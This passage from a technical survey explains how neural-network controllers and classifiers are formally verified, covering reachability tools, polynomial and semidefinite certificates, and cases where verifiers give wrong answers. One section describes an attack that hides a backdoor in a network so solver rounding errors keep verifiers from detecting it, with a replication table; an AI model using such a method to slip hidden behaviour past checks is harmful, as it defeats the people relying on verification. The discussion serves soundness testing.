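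In the second experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons flew a simulated quadrotor along a planned path between obstacles. At each step, the network chose one of eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. The quadrotor had to stay within 0.32 meters of its plan in each direction for 30 steps. Verisig proved this for all 16 boxes of starting positions, taking between 11 and 59 minutes per box. The discrete choices made this harder than Mountain Car. When a set of states could lead to more than one choice, the solver had to follow each one separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

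Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig with a mixed-integer program solved by Gurobi, using networks alone, without a plant. For Gurobi, they replaced each sigmoid with about 100 straight segments to match Verisig's accuracy, so a layer of 128 neurons needed about 12,800 binary variables. Gurobi was faster on small networks and on wide, shallow ones. As the depth increased from two to ten layers, its running time grew exponentially, while Verisig's grew linearly. Gurobi's running time was also less predictable, and it solved one nine-layer network much faster than an eight-layer one. The test used one small range of starting positions, so it is better evidence about the effect of depth than about which method is faster in general.

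### Replacing the network with a polynomial

Later tools describe the network's output as a polynomial in the plant's state plus an error interval, instead of solving a differential equation for each neuron. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) made this change to Verisig by replacing each sigmoid with a Taylor series, a polynomial that matches the curve's value and derivatives at one point.

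In the example network, the first neuron's weighted sum z1 ranges from 0.9 to 1.4. Expanding around the midpoint gives:

σ(z1) = 0.7595 + 0.1827(z1 − 1.15) − 0.0474(z1 − 1.15)² ± 0.00013

Doing the same for the second neuron and combining the results gives

u = 6.121 + 0.253(x1 − 2.5) + 0.554(x2 − 1.5) − (small quadratic terms) ± 0.0015.

The polynomial gives u to within 0.0015 for each state, so the tool can use the connection between state and command when it computes how the plant moves next. An interval would give only the range of u, from 5.69 to 6.49.

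Huang and colleagues describe the procedure most of these tools share. For each control step, the tool computes a set containing every command the network can give for the current set of states. It then computes a flowpipe for the plant under those commands and uses the set of states at the end of the step as the starting set for the next.

### How errors accumulate

A one-variable machine shows why the connection between state and command matters. Suppose its state x starts between −1 and 1 and becomes x + u at each step, and the controller's command is u = −0.5x. The state then halves at every step. Suppose also that the tool knows the controller only to within ±0.01. The limits it can prove on the size of x depend on what it keeps from one step to the next:

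| What the tool keeps | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limit | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Intervals only | 1.51 | 7.7 | 59 |
| Polynomial in the starting state, plus an error interval | 0.51 | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Polynomial, with earlier errors also tracked | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If the tool tracks only intervals, it must include the combination x = 1 and u = 0.5, even though the controller would output −0.5 at x = 1. The computed limit therefore grows by about half at each step, while the real machine settles down.

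The polynomial removes this problem for the starting state but not for the error interval. An error of 0.01 in x also changes u by −0.005, and the two effects partly cancel in the real machine. The tool treats them as independent and adds them, so each step multiplies the old error by 1.5 instead of 0.5. After ten steps, the error interval accounts for almost the entire limit.

Converting between types of sets can also lose these connections. JuliaReach, for example, uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling et al., 2022) explains that simple conversions lose dependencies in every control cycle, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless. The paper limits this loss with a special form of zonotope designed for the conversion.

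### Verisig 2.0

Verisig 2.0 uses two techniques from the analysis of hybrid systems to slow the growth of the error interval.

The first, preconditioning, deals with sets that are tilted relative to the axes. In the running example, the possible pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond with an area of 8, but the smallest upright box around it has an area of 16. Enclosing a tilted set in an upright box adds false states at every layer, a problem called the wrapping effect. Verisig 2.0 rotates the coordinates to line up with the set before computing each layer's activation functions.

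The second technique, shrink wrapping, replaces a polynomial and its error interval with a slightly larger set that has no error interval. The tool can then track the old error as part of the state. In the one-variable machine, that error would halve at the next step instead of growing. But the new set is a box that ignores relations between the state variables, so shrink wrapping too often makes the result worse. Verisig 2.0 applies it only when the error interval is larger than one millionth and also larger than 1 percent of the set's total range.

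Ivanov and colleagues tested the tool on 17 networks from ten control problems. It proved the required property for 16, compared with 11 for the previous version of Verisig. One of the networks drove a small racing car using 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner. The new version took 57 minutes to prove that the car would not crash, and the old one took more than 14 hours. Some of that speed comes from using 40 processor cores, but the new version took only 61 minutes on one core. NNV, whose star sets work best with ReLU networks, proved none of the 13 properties they tried it on.

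### Bernstein polynomials: ReachNN and POLAR

A Taylor series needs derivatives, and ReLU has none at zero. ReachNN uses Bernstein polynomials instead, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. For a function f of one input between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d)·C(d, k)·x^k·(1 − x)^(d−k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d.

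For a ReLU whose input ranges from −2 to 2, degree 2 requires the values at −2, 0 and 2, which are 0, 0 and 2. After rescaling the input, the polynomial is (z + 2)²/8. It is never below the ReLU and never more than 0.5 above it, so

ReLU(z) = 0.125z² + 0.5z + 0.25 ± 0.25.

The zonotope rule gave 0.5z + 0.5 ± 0.5 for the same neuron, with twice the error.

ReachNN approximates the whole network at once. It evaluates the network on a grid of inputs and bounds the error between grid points using a limit on how fast the output can change. It can therefore handle networks that mix several activation functions. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even three values for each of the racing car's 21 measurements would require more than 10 billion evaluations. A later version, ReachNN*, was already slow in a test with four state variables and a sigmoid network,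 taking 13,402 seconds compared with 50 for Verisig 2.0.

POLAR avoids this growth by approximating one neuron at a time, since each activation function has only one input. It uses Bernstein polynomials for the activation functions and Taylor models to carry the results through the network. It also keeps some error terms symbolic, so that later steps can account for where they came from. *POLAR-Express* (2023) compares an improved version with six other tools and reports that it was the fastest and gave the tightest reachable sets overall.

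### Polynomial zonotopes: CORA

A polynomial zonotope is a zonotope that also allows powers and products of its noise variables, so it can represent curved sets and sets with dents, which ordinary zonotopes and star sets cannot. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) extended CORA, a tool for analyzing physical systems, with a method for verifying neural networks that uses these sets.

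Their method replaces each activation function with a quadratic polynomial and adds a new noise variable for the error. One of their rules for ReLU gives the same polynomial as the Bernstein calculation above when the input ranges from −2 to 2. Applying it to both neurons of the running example gives

y = x1 + 0.25·x1² + 0.25·x2² + 0.5 ± 0.5.

Since each square lies between 0 and 1, y lies between −1 and 2.5. The upper bound exactly equals the limit of 2.5, so it proves the limit without splitting. Ordinary zonotopes gave an upper bound of 3. The lower bound of −1 is loose, because the true minimum is 0.

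In a closed loop, the sets of states and commands share the same noise variables, including those for earlier errors. This corresponds to the last row of the table for the one-variable machine. However, squaring creates many new terms in each layer, so the tool has to merge some of them or use linear approximations in deeper layers.

Kochdumper and colleagues report that CORA was clearly faster than the other tools on all but two of their benchmarks, often taking 1 to 3 seconds where others took tens or hundreds. The other tools' times came from earlier publications, which used different computers. CORA failed on one tanh network that POLAR had verified in 3 seconds.

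### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for networks in control loops and runs all of its tools on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. One of the four, CROWN-Reach, combines the bound propagation of α,β-CROWN with the Taylor models of Flow*.

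CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved 14 properties and found 7 violations. These results show how much the tools can differ on the same problem:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | holds, 3 s | holds, 3 s | holds, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | holds, 33 s | holds, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | holds, 67 s | holds, 825 s |
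| Robot navigation, ordinary training | holds, 412 s | holds, 135 s | unknown |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | holds, 2 s | holds, 22 s | holds, 8 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | holds for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

Splitting the starting set takes much of the time. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions.

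The two navigation controllers have the same size and perform the same task, but the one trained on whole sets of states was easier to verify than the one trained on individual states. As with image classifiers, training can affect how hard a network is to verify more than size does.

The pole benchmark is difficult because the controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. The tools must therefore pass their sets through the network 500 times, and each pass adds error.

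No tool has solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft's speed limit falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, although CORA's reachable set also grew out of control. There is also little margin, because in one corner of the starting set the spacecraft is already within 2 percent of its speed limit. With the range of starting velocities halved, JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft stays within the limit.

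The networks in these benchmarks have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, which makes them far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers handle in isolation. The verdicts were almost the same as in the previous edition, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). The main change was in speed. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

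The verdict also depends on how the tool models the control loop. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The other three tools proved that a controller for a single pendulum meets its requirement, but the same controller violates it when updates are continuous.

VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark related to ACAS Xu, raises a similar issue because a pilot carries out the network's advice. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only fixed strategies, such as always choosing the middle option. With that strategy, an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second stays safe, but it becomes unsafe if the pilot always chooses the option that brings it closer to the other aircraft. The violations are real because a pilot could respond that way. The proofs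 cover only the strategies checked, so a pilot who varied the response could still cause a conflict.

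## What is gained by writing a network as polynomial equations?

The translations so far express a ReLU as a choice between two cases, using a binary variable, an "or" or a divided set. Polynomial equations express the same choice by requiring the product of two quantities to be zero. Solvers for such equations track products of neurons, which contain information that a linear relaxation lacks. In the running example, that information is enough to prove the limit of 2.5 without branching.

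### An exact equation for ReLU

For a ReLU with input z and output h, three conditions are enough:

- h(h − z) = 0
- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so h is either 0 or z. If h = 0, the third condition requires z ≤ 0. If h = z, the second requires z ≥ 0. These are the two cases of the ReLU, so the translation is exact, unlike the polynomial approximations used for closed loops, which have an error term. It also needs no bounds l and u.

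A binary variable can also be written as a polynomial equation, since a(a − 1) = 0 allows only 0 and 1. No finite set of polynomial conditions describes the sigmoid curve exactly, so Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, bound it with polynomial inequalities. Their simplest condition, (h − 0.5)(0.25z + 0.5 − h) ≥ 0, keeps h between the line h = 0.5 and the sigmoid's tangent at z = 0. They call this condition very conservative and in practice use two tighter ones of the same kind.

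### Proving that a system has no solution

To prove the limit of 2.5, a verifier adds y ≥ 2.5 to the network's equations and shows that the combined system has no solution. With linear inequalities, the proof is a weighted sum of the inequalities that gives a contradiction. With polynomials, the weights can be polynomials too, but a weight on an inequality must never be negative, which can be guaranteed by using a sum of squares.

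The Positivstellensatz, a theorem of real algebraic geometry, guarantees that a proof of this kind exists whenever the system has no real solution. Write every inequality as g ≥ 0 and every equation as e = 0. The number −1 then equals a sum of three kinds of terms:

- sums of squares
- sums of squares multiplied by one of the g's, or by a product of several
- any polynomials multiplied by the e's

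At a real solution, the first two kinds would be at least 0 and the third would be 0, so the total could not be −1.

With d = h1 − h2, the following equation is a certificate for the running example:

12(y − 2.5) + 12(1 − x1) + 4(1.5 + x1 − y)² + 4(d − x2)² + 4(1 − x1²) + 4(1 − x2²) = −1

The equation holds for every input. At (1, 0), for instance, where y = 2 and d = 0, the six terms are −6, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to −1. In general, subtracting 8·h1(h1 − z1) + 8·h2(h2 − z2) from the left side changes nothing, because both products are zero, and expanding the result leaves −1. Over the allowed square, every term except the first is at least 0, so the first must be negative, which means y < 2.5.

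The certificate comes from adding the two ReLU equations, which gives h1² + h2² = h1·z1 + h2·z2. In terms of y and d, the left side is (y² + d²)/2 and the right side is x1·y + x2·d. Rearranging gives

(y − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right side is at most 2, so y is at most x1 + √2, and therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.414.

### How a solver finds a certificate

A solver can find the squares and weights by fixing a maximum degree and treating the coefficients as unknowns.

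A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀQm, where m lists products of the variables and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix. This means that Q is symmetric and vᵀQv is never negative for any list of numbers v. For example, x² − 2xh + 2h² equals (x − h)² + h². Here m = (x, h) and Q has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Matching coefficients gives linear equations in the entries of Q, so the method can search for Q by solving a semidefinite program, which optimizes a linear function subject to linear conditions and the requirement that a matrix be positive semidefinite. Solvers can handle these programs in polynomial time, whereas deciding whether a general polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard.

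Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares; the standard example is Motzkin's polynomial, a⁴b² + a²b⁴ − 3a²b² + 1. A failed search at one degree therefore doesn't show that the property is false, and the solver can try again at a higher degree. The resulting sequence of programs is called Lasserre's hierarchy. Chen, Magron and colleagues explain in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) that its bounds never get worse as the degree rises, and that under a mild condition on bounded problems they converge to the true optimum.

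Higher degrees are expensive. With n variables and certificates of degree 2k, the list m contains every product of up to k variables, so the matrix has C(n + k, k) rows:

| Variables | Rows at degree 2 | Rows at degree 4 | Rows at degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the running example) | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 66 | 67 | 2,278 | 52,394 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 167,668,501 |

Most semidefinite verifiers stay at degree 2.

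### What the products record

The same program can also be seen as a relaxation of the network. The solver replaces every product, such as h1·h2 or x1², with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. Each entry behaves like an average over a mixture of points, and the equations only have to hold on average.

The linear relaxation also works with averages, but only of single variables. Its bound of 3 came from x = (1, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1 and h1 = h2 = 1.5. Suppose these values are averages over real behaviors of each neuron. Since z1 stays between −2 and 2, its neuron can have an average input of 1 and an average output of 1.5 only if z1 is 2 three-quarters of the time and −2 the rest. The same is true of z2, so z1² and z2² both average 4, for a total of 8. But z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²), which is at most 4 on the square. The linear relaxation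 does not rule out these averages because it has no variables for the squares.

The semidefinite relaxation still admits some false solutions. The one that reaches 2.414 is an equal mixture of two points. The first has x = (1, 1), h1 = 1.707 and h2 = 0.707, and the second has x = (1, −1) with the values of h1 and h2 swapped. The ReLU equation h1(h1 − z1) = 0 fails at both points, because the left side is −0.5 at the first and 0.5 at the second, but it holds on average.

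Multiplying inequalities together can remove such solutions. For the first neuron, the ReLU equation implies

(1 − x1)(1 + x2 − h1) = (1 + x2 − h1)² + (1 + x2)(h1 − z1).

The last term is a product of two nonnegative quantities, so the right side is never negative. If x1 is less than 1, then h1 ≤ 1 + x2. If x1 = 1, both terms on the right must be 0, so h1 = 1 + x2. The inequality h1 ≤ 1 + x2 therefore holds in both cases, and it is one of the two cutting planes that made the linear program exact. The lowest-order relaxation leaves out products like (1 + x2)(h1 − z1). Verifiers can add them, but the number of possible products grows with the square of the number of inequalities.

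### Using the layers to shrink the matrix

Newton and Papachristodoulou shrank the matrix by using the fact that each neuron's equations involve only its own layer and the one before. This makes most of the matrix's entries unnecessary, and a theorem about such patterns lets the solver replace the large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of neighboring layers. For example, a network with two inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons each has 66 variables before the outputs. At degree 4, the full matrix would have 2,278 rows, while the matrix for two neighboring hidden layers would have only 153.

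They tested this on networks with random weights, enlarging each network until the solver took more than 1,000 seconds. For ReLU networks with 100 layers, the version without this decomposition exceeded that limit with two neurons per layer. The version with it handled larger networks, and at the lowest degree it also scaled better than DeepSDP, an earlier semidefinite method for ReLU networks. On a network with eight layers of eight neurons, it gave the same bounds as DeepSDP at the lowest degree. Second-degree weights gave nearly exact bounds but took longer.

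Newton and Papachristodoulou also obtained tight bounds for a sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons, where interval bounds were very loose. But that network's output converged to a single point, so the tight bound is weaker evidence than the network's size suggests. They left trained networks to future work.

### Lipschitz constants

Chen and colleagues instead used polynomials to study how fast a network's output can change. A network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. A single upper bound on L can certify robustness around many inputs.

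The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, depending on the sign of z. Chen and colleagues express the slope v exactly with

v(v − 1) = 0 and (v − 1/2)z ≥ 0.

In the running example, y changes at the rate v1 + v2 in the x1 direction and v1 − v2 in the x2 direction. If distance means the larger of the changes to the two inputs, then L is the largest possible value of |v1 + v2| + |v1 − v2|, which is 2. The output at (0, 0) is 0 and every allowed input lies within distance 1 of that point, so y is at most 2, which is its exact maximum. The usual shortcut of multiplying separate constants for each layer gives 2 × 2 = 4.

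For larger networks, the second level of the hierarchy is too big. With 1,000 inputs, even a version that uses sparsity needs matrices with about half a million rows. Chen and colleagues used a partly second-order relaxation that takes less computation. For a fully connected random network with 80 inputs and one hidden layer of 80 neurons, they obtained an upper bound of 2.68 on the constant. An earlier method based on linear programming gave 4.68 and took about seven times as long. Random sampling showed that the constant was at least 1.86.

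The speed advantage disappeared with a second hidden layer. On a network with 40 inputs and layers of 40 and 10 neurons, their bound was 2.05, compared with 3.57, but took 27 times as long to compute. Sampling found only 0.62, so both bounds may be far too high. Each comparison uses a single random network.

### Semidefinite verifiers for image classifiers

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, 2018) introduced a semidefinite relaxation that applies to any ReLU network. They showed that it was tighter than earlier relaxations and gave useful robustness guarantees for three networks trained without regard to the relaxation.

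Later work has mostly tried to make this approach faster. These verifiers solve a separate program for each wrong class, so a classifier with 100 classes needs up to 99 programs per image. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines them into one. It adds a binary variable for each wrong class, requires exactly one of them to be 1, and lets the solver find the most dangerous class. It also eliminates neurons that are always active by substitution, and uses the time saved to add many more products of inequalities.

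| Network | Boyer and colleagues | Earlier layer-by-layer method |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 × 100 neurons | 25 of 96 images, 5,896 s each | 41 of 96, 559 s each |
| Digits, 9 × 200 neurons | 71 of 100, 5,054 s each | 56 of 100, 906 s each |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 121 of 139, 2,091 s each | 72,136 s for a single image |

The single program clearly helps when there are many classes. With ten classes, the older method is faster, and on the smallest network it also proves more. In the CIFAR-100 test, the network classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly and each pixel could change by only 0.001, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The single program also takes more than half an hour per image, which is far slower than bound propagation.

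*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the semidefinite relaxation once, to derive mathematically a better formula for bound propagation with only one extra parameter per layer. This avoids solving a semidefinite program for the whole network. The paper reports that full semidefinite relaxations take time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of neurons and become impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

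The formula is for inputs that lie within a given straight-line distance of an example. Ordinary bound propagation encloses this ball in a box before relaxing the ReLUs, and with n inputs the corners of the box are √n times as far away as the edge of the ball. Suppose two neurons have inputs z1 and z2 in a disc of radius 1. The usual upper lines give

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant can be 0.707 instead of 1. This lowers the upper bound on the disc from 1.707, which the usual lines give, to 1.414, the true maximum. For n neurons centered on zero, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

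On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, the difference was large:

| Method | Images proved robust | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds with tuned slopes | 2.5% | 47 s per image |
| The same with branch and bound (β-CROWN) | 5% | 289 s per image |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s per image |

Attacks succeeded on enough images that no method could exceed 72.5 percent. However, Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which explains why even the crude product did well. The results also don't carry over to the more common condition that limits the change to each pixel separately, because the allowed inputs then already form a box.

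The full semidefinite relaxation is still tighter when it is feasible to run. On a small digit classifier, it proved 53 percent of images robust, just below the upper limit of 54 percent, but took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN proved 32.5 percent in 2.5 seconds per image, and branch and bound with cutting planes proved 41 percent in 173 seconds.

### Networks that are polynomials themselves

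If a network's activation functions are polynomials, its outputs are polynomials in its inputs, and no ReLU equations are needed. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) study networks that raise each weighted sum to a fixed power p. Such a network's predicted class changes where two scores are equal, and one polynomial equation describes that surface. An example's robustness is its straight-line distance to the nearest such surface.

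At the nearest point, the line from the example meets the surface at a right angle. Every point that satisfies this condition is called a critical point, including the farthest point on a closed surface. With n inputs, the critical points are the solutions of n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns, so a method that finds every solution can pick the closest real one.

Replacing the ReLUs of the running example with squares gives y = z1² + z2² = 2·x1² + 2·x2². The points where y = 2.5 form a circle of radius 1.118. The distance from the input (0.5, 0) to a point on this circle has two critical points, where the circle crosses the horizontal axis, and the distances there are 0.618 and 1.618. Every input within 0.618 of (0.5, 0) therefore has y below 2.5.

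The Euclidean distance degree is the number of critical points for a typical example, counting solutions in complex numbers as well as real ones. Alexandr and colleagues proved that for one hidden layer of h neurons with typical weights, it is

p·(1 + (p − 1) + (p − 1)² + … + (p − 1)^(m−1)), where m is the smaller of n and h.

For squares, the number of critical points is 2m, where m is the number of inputs, which gives 4 for two inputs and two neurons. A typical ellipse has 4, but the circle has only 2 because its equal weights are a special case. For cubes, the number is 9 when m = 2, 21 when m = 3 and 45 when m = 4. With the 784 pixels of a digit image and at least as many neurons, squares give 1,568 critical points and cubes give about 3 × 10^236. Most critical points are not real, but the method below has to find the complex ones as well.

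Alexandr and colleagues also counted critical points for a simplified form of self-attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. Their version leaves out the softmax, so each output is a cubic polynomial. With ten input numbers, a typical cubic surface has 3,069 critical points, but the attention modules had at most 1,155. That maximum came from arranging the numbers as two positions with five numbers each, while five positions with two numbers each gave at most 117. This suggests that the structure of attention makes the problem easier than its degree implies, although Alexandr and colleagues have no formula that explains the counts.

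### Homotopy continuation

To find all the critical points, Alexandr and colleagues use homotopy continuation. It starts from a system G whose solutions are known and gradually changes it into the system F that needs solving:

H(x, t) = γ(1 − t)G(x) + tF(x), with t going from 0 to 1.

For example, to solve x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, the method can start from x³ − 1 = 0, which has three known complex solutions. As t increases, these solutions move along paths that end at 2, 1 + √3·i and 1 − √3·i. At each step, the program predicts the next position from the current direction of the path, then corrects it with Newton's method. The constant γ is a complex number chosen at random so that, with probability one, the paths do not meet before the end.

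Alexandr and colleagues tested this on 160 queries about networks with eight inputs, two classes and one hidden layer of 6 or 10 neurons. The method reported a violation in all 80 queries that had planted counterexamples. Each query took less than 0.1 seconds with squares and about 5 seconds with cubes.

The paper describes the certificates as provably correct whenever the algebraic problem can be solved. The mathematics guarantees that the paths lead to every isolated solution, but following them numerically doesn't prove that the program has found them all. If a step is too long, the program can land on a neighboring path, find one solution twice and miss another. It also counts a solution as real only if its imaginary parts are below a tolerance, so it can discard a real solution that it computed inaccurately. If the lost solution is the nearest one, the reported distance is too large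 and the verifier may answer "holds" when a counterexample exists. The 80 correct answers are encouraging test results, but they don't prove that the verifier is always correct.

The distance degree is an upper limit on the number of critical points, so if a program finds that many and rigorously shows that they are distinct solutions, it has found them all. If it finds fewer, it may have missed some, or special weights or an unusual example may have reduced the number of solutions, as with the circle. This check is not available for the attention modules, because their degrees came from a numerical search that stopped when it no longer found new solutions.

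## When can a verifier's answer be wrong about its own mathematical model?

An exact translation and a complete solver are guaranteed to give the right answer about the real-number network only if the arithmetic is perfect and the program has no mistakes. Real verifiers meet neither condition, so they sometimes report "holds" for a property that fails.

### Solver tolerances

Optimization solvers round their calculations, so they accept a small error in each constraint, up to a limit called the feasibility tolerance. Binary variables have a tolerance too, so a value of 0.000001 may count as 0.

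Suppose a solver with that tolerance receives the running example with the valid but loose bounds l = −1,000,000 and u = 1,000,000. If a = 0.000001, the constraint h ≤ u·a lets a neuron that should be off output 1. If a = 0.999999, the constraint h ≤ z − l(1 − a) lets an active neuron output z + 1. Both neurons can exceed their true outputs by 1, so the solver can report a maximum of 4 for y instead of 2. With the tight bounds −2 and 2, the same tolerance allows an error of only 0.000002 per neuron.

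Errors of this kind produce false violations, which can be detected by running the network on the reported input. A different tolerance can produce a false "holds" because it lets the solver stop when no change to a variable would improve the objective by more than some tiny amount per unit. If that amount is one millionth, and the task is to maximize 0.0000005·x for x between 0 and a billion, the solver may stop at x = 0 and report a maximum of 0, when the true maximum is 500. Solvers simplify and rescale problems to avoid obvious cases like this one, but they can't rule out every such error.

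In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver. They hid a backdoor in a network in such a way that the solver's errors kept the verifier from noticing it. *No Soundness in the Real World* repeated the attack in 2025 on the first 100 images of the MNIST test set. A correct verifier should have certified none of them:

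| Result | Verifiers |
|---|---|
| Missed the backdoor | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, RefinePoly |
| Certified no images | DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN, β-CROWN in 64-bit arithmetic |
| No result | RefineZono (Gurobi error), β-CROWN in 32-bit arithmetic (no 32-bit version of the attack) |

The three verifiers that failed all use optimization in some form. RefinePoly adds a mixed-integer solver to DeepPoly to make it complete. DeepPoly alone passed, so the solver is the likely cause of RefinePoly's failure. Passing this test is weak evidence of soundness in general, because the attack targets only one kind of error.

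### Rounding in bound propagation

Bound propagation needs no solver, but rounding can still make its answer wrong. Suppose a verifier keeps three significant digits and the exact upper bound on an output is 2.504. If it rounds to the nearest value, it gets 2.50 and would falsely confirm a limit of 2.5. Rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down avoids this. The verifier then gets 2.51, which is above the limit, and answers "unknown".

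Computers keep about 7 significant digits in 32-bit arithmetic and 16 in 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding errors usually start out tiny. They grow when large weights multiply them or when large numbers nearly cancel. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 gives 0 instead of 1, because 1,001 rounds to 1,000.

Rounding outward at every step takes extra work, and tools differ in where they do it. PyRAT runs on both CPUs and GPUs, but in the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected, its developers promise floating-point soundness only for analyses on CPUs.

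### Programming errors and SoundnessBench

A bug can make a verifier wrong by any amount. A false "holds" is hard to notice because, if no other tool can find a counterexample, nobody knows whether the property holds. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by training networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance.

The training must make the network misclassify the chosen inputs but correctly classify the nearby inputs that an attack would try, and these goals conflict. To keep the counterexamples hidden, Zhou and colleagues asked for the wrong class to win by only a small margin, and trained each network against the attack's 300 most recent attempts on each example. They then discarded every counterexample that a much stronger attack found using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the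 two networks they examined closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified input.

Any "holds" on one of these 206 queries is false. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, three of the four verifiers tested gave some:

| Verifier | False "holds" | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | The same two |
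| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None, but it did not support transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | None, but it did not support transformers |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools used. Average pooling slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the values inside it. The library treated the window as if it always moved by its own width. When windows overlapped, it therefore computed bounds for a different pooling operation from the one in the network, and gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Because the two verifiers shared this code, their agreement was not independent evidence that a property held.

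The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine.

The benchmark can expose an unsound verifier but cannot show that one is sound. Most of the queries ended with neither a proof nor a counterexample, and a run that times out cannot reveal a bug. Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary queries so that developers could not assume that every query had a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used a version without these ordinary queries, and its public description stated that every query had a counterexample. In the 2026 version, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 queries.

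### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and gives 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues count a "violated" without a valid counterexample as incorrect, along with any "holds" that another tool's counterexample disproves:

| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported answers | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP (sentence classification) |
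| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a benchmark about detecting unfamiliar inputs |
| SobolBox | 2 | |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had none. One of them was Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

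Many of Agate's penalties were probably for real violations that it reported badly. Its developer traced many of the errors to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made them invalid. The results fit this explanation, since other tools found 662 violations on safeNLP, where Agate received 661 penalties, and Agate received credit for no violations on any benchmark. Neither Agate's total nor the other tools' totals separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples.

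The count can also miss errors, because a false "holds" is penalized only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported "holds" for every query in a vision transformer benchmark and no tool found a violation, but the result later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT reported "holds" for all 200 queries in the vision transformer benchmark, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Again no tool found a violation, so ACT received full marks. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's answers is wrong, but the competition had no way to confirm the 77 or more that α,β-CROWN could not prove.

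### Checking counterexamples

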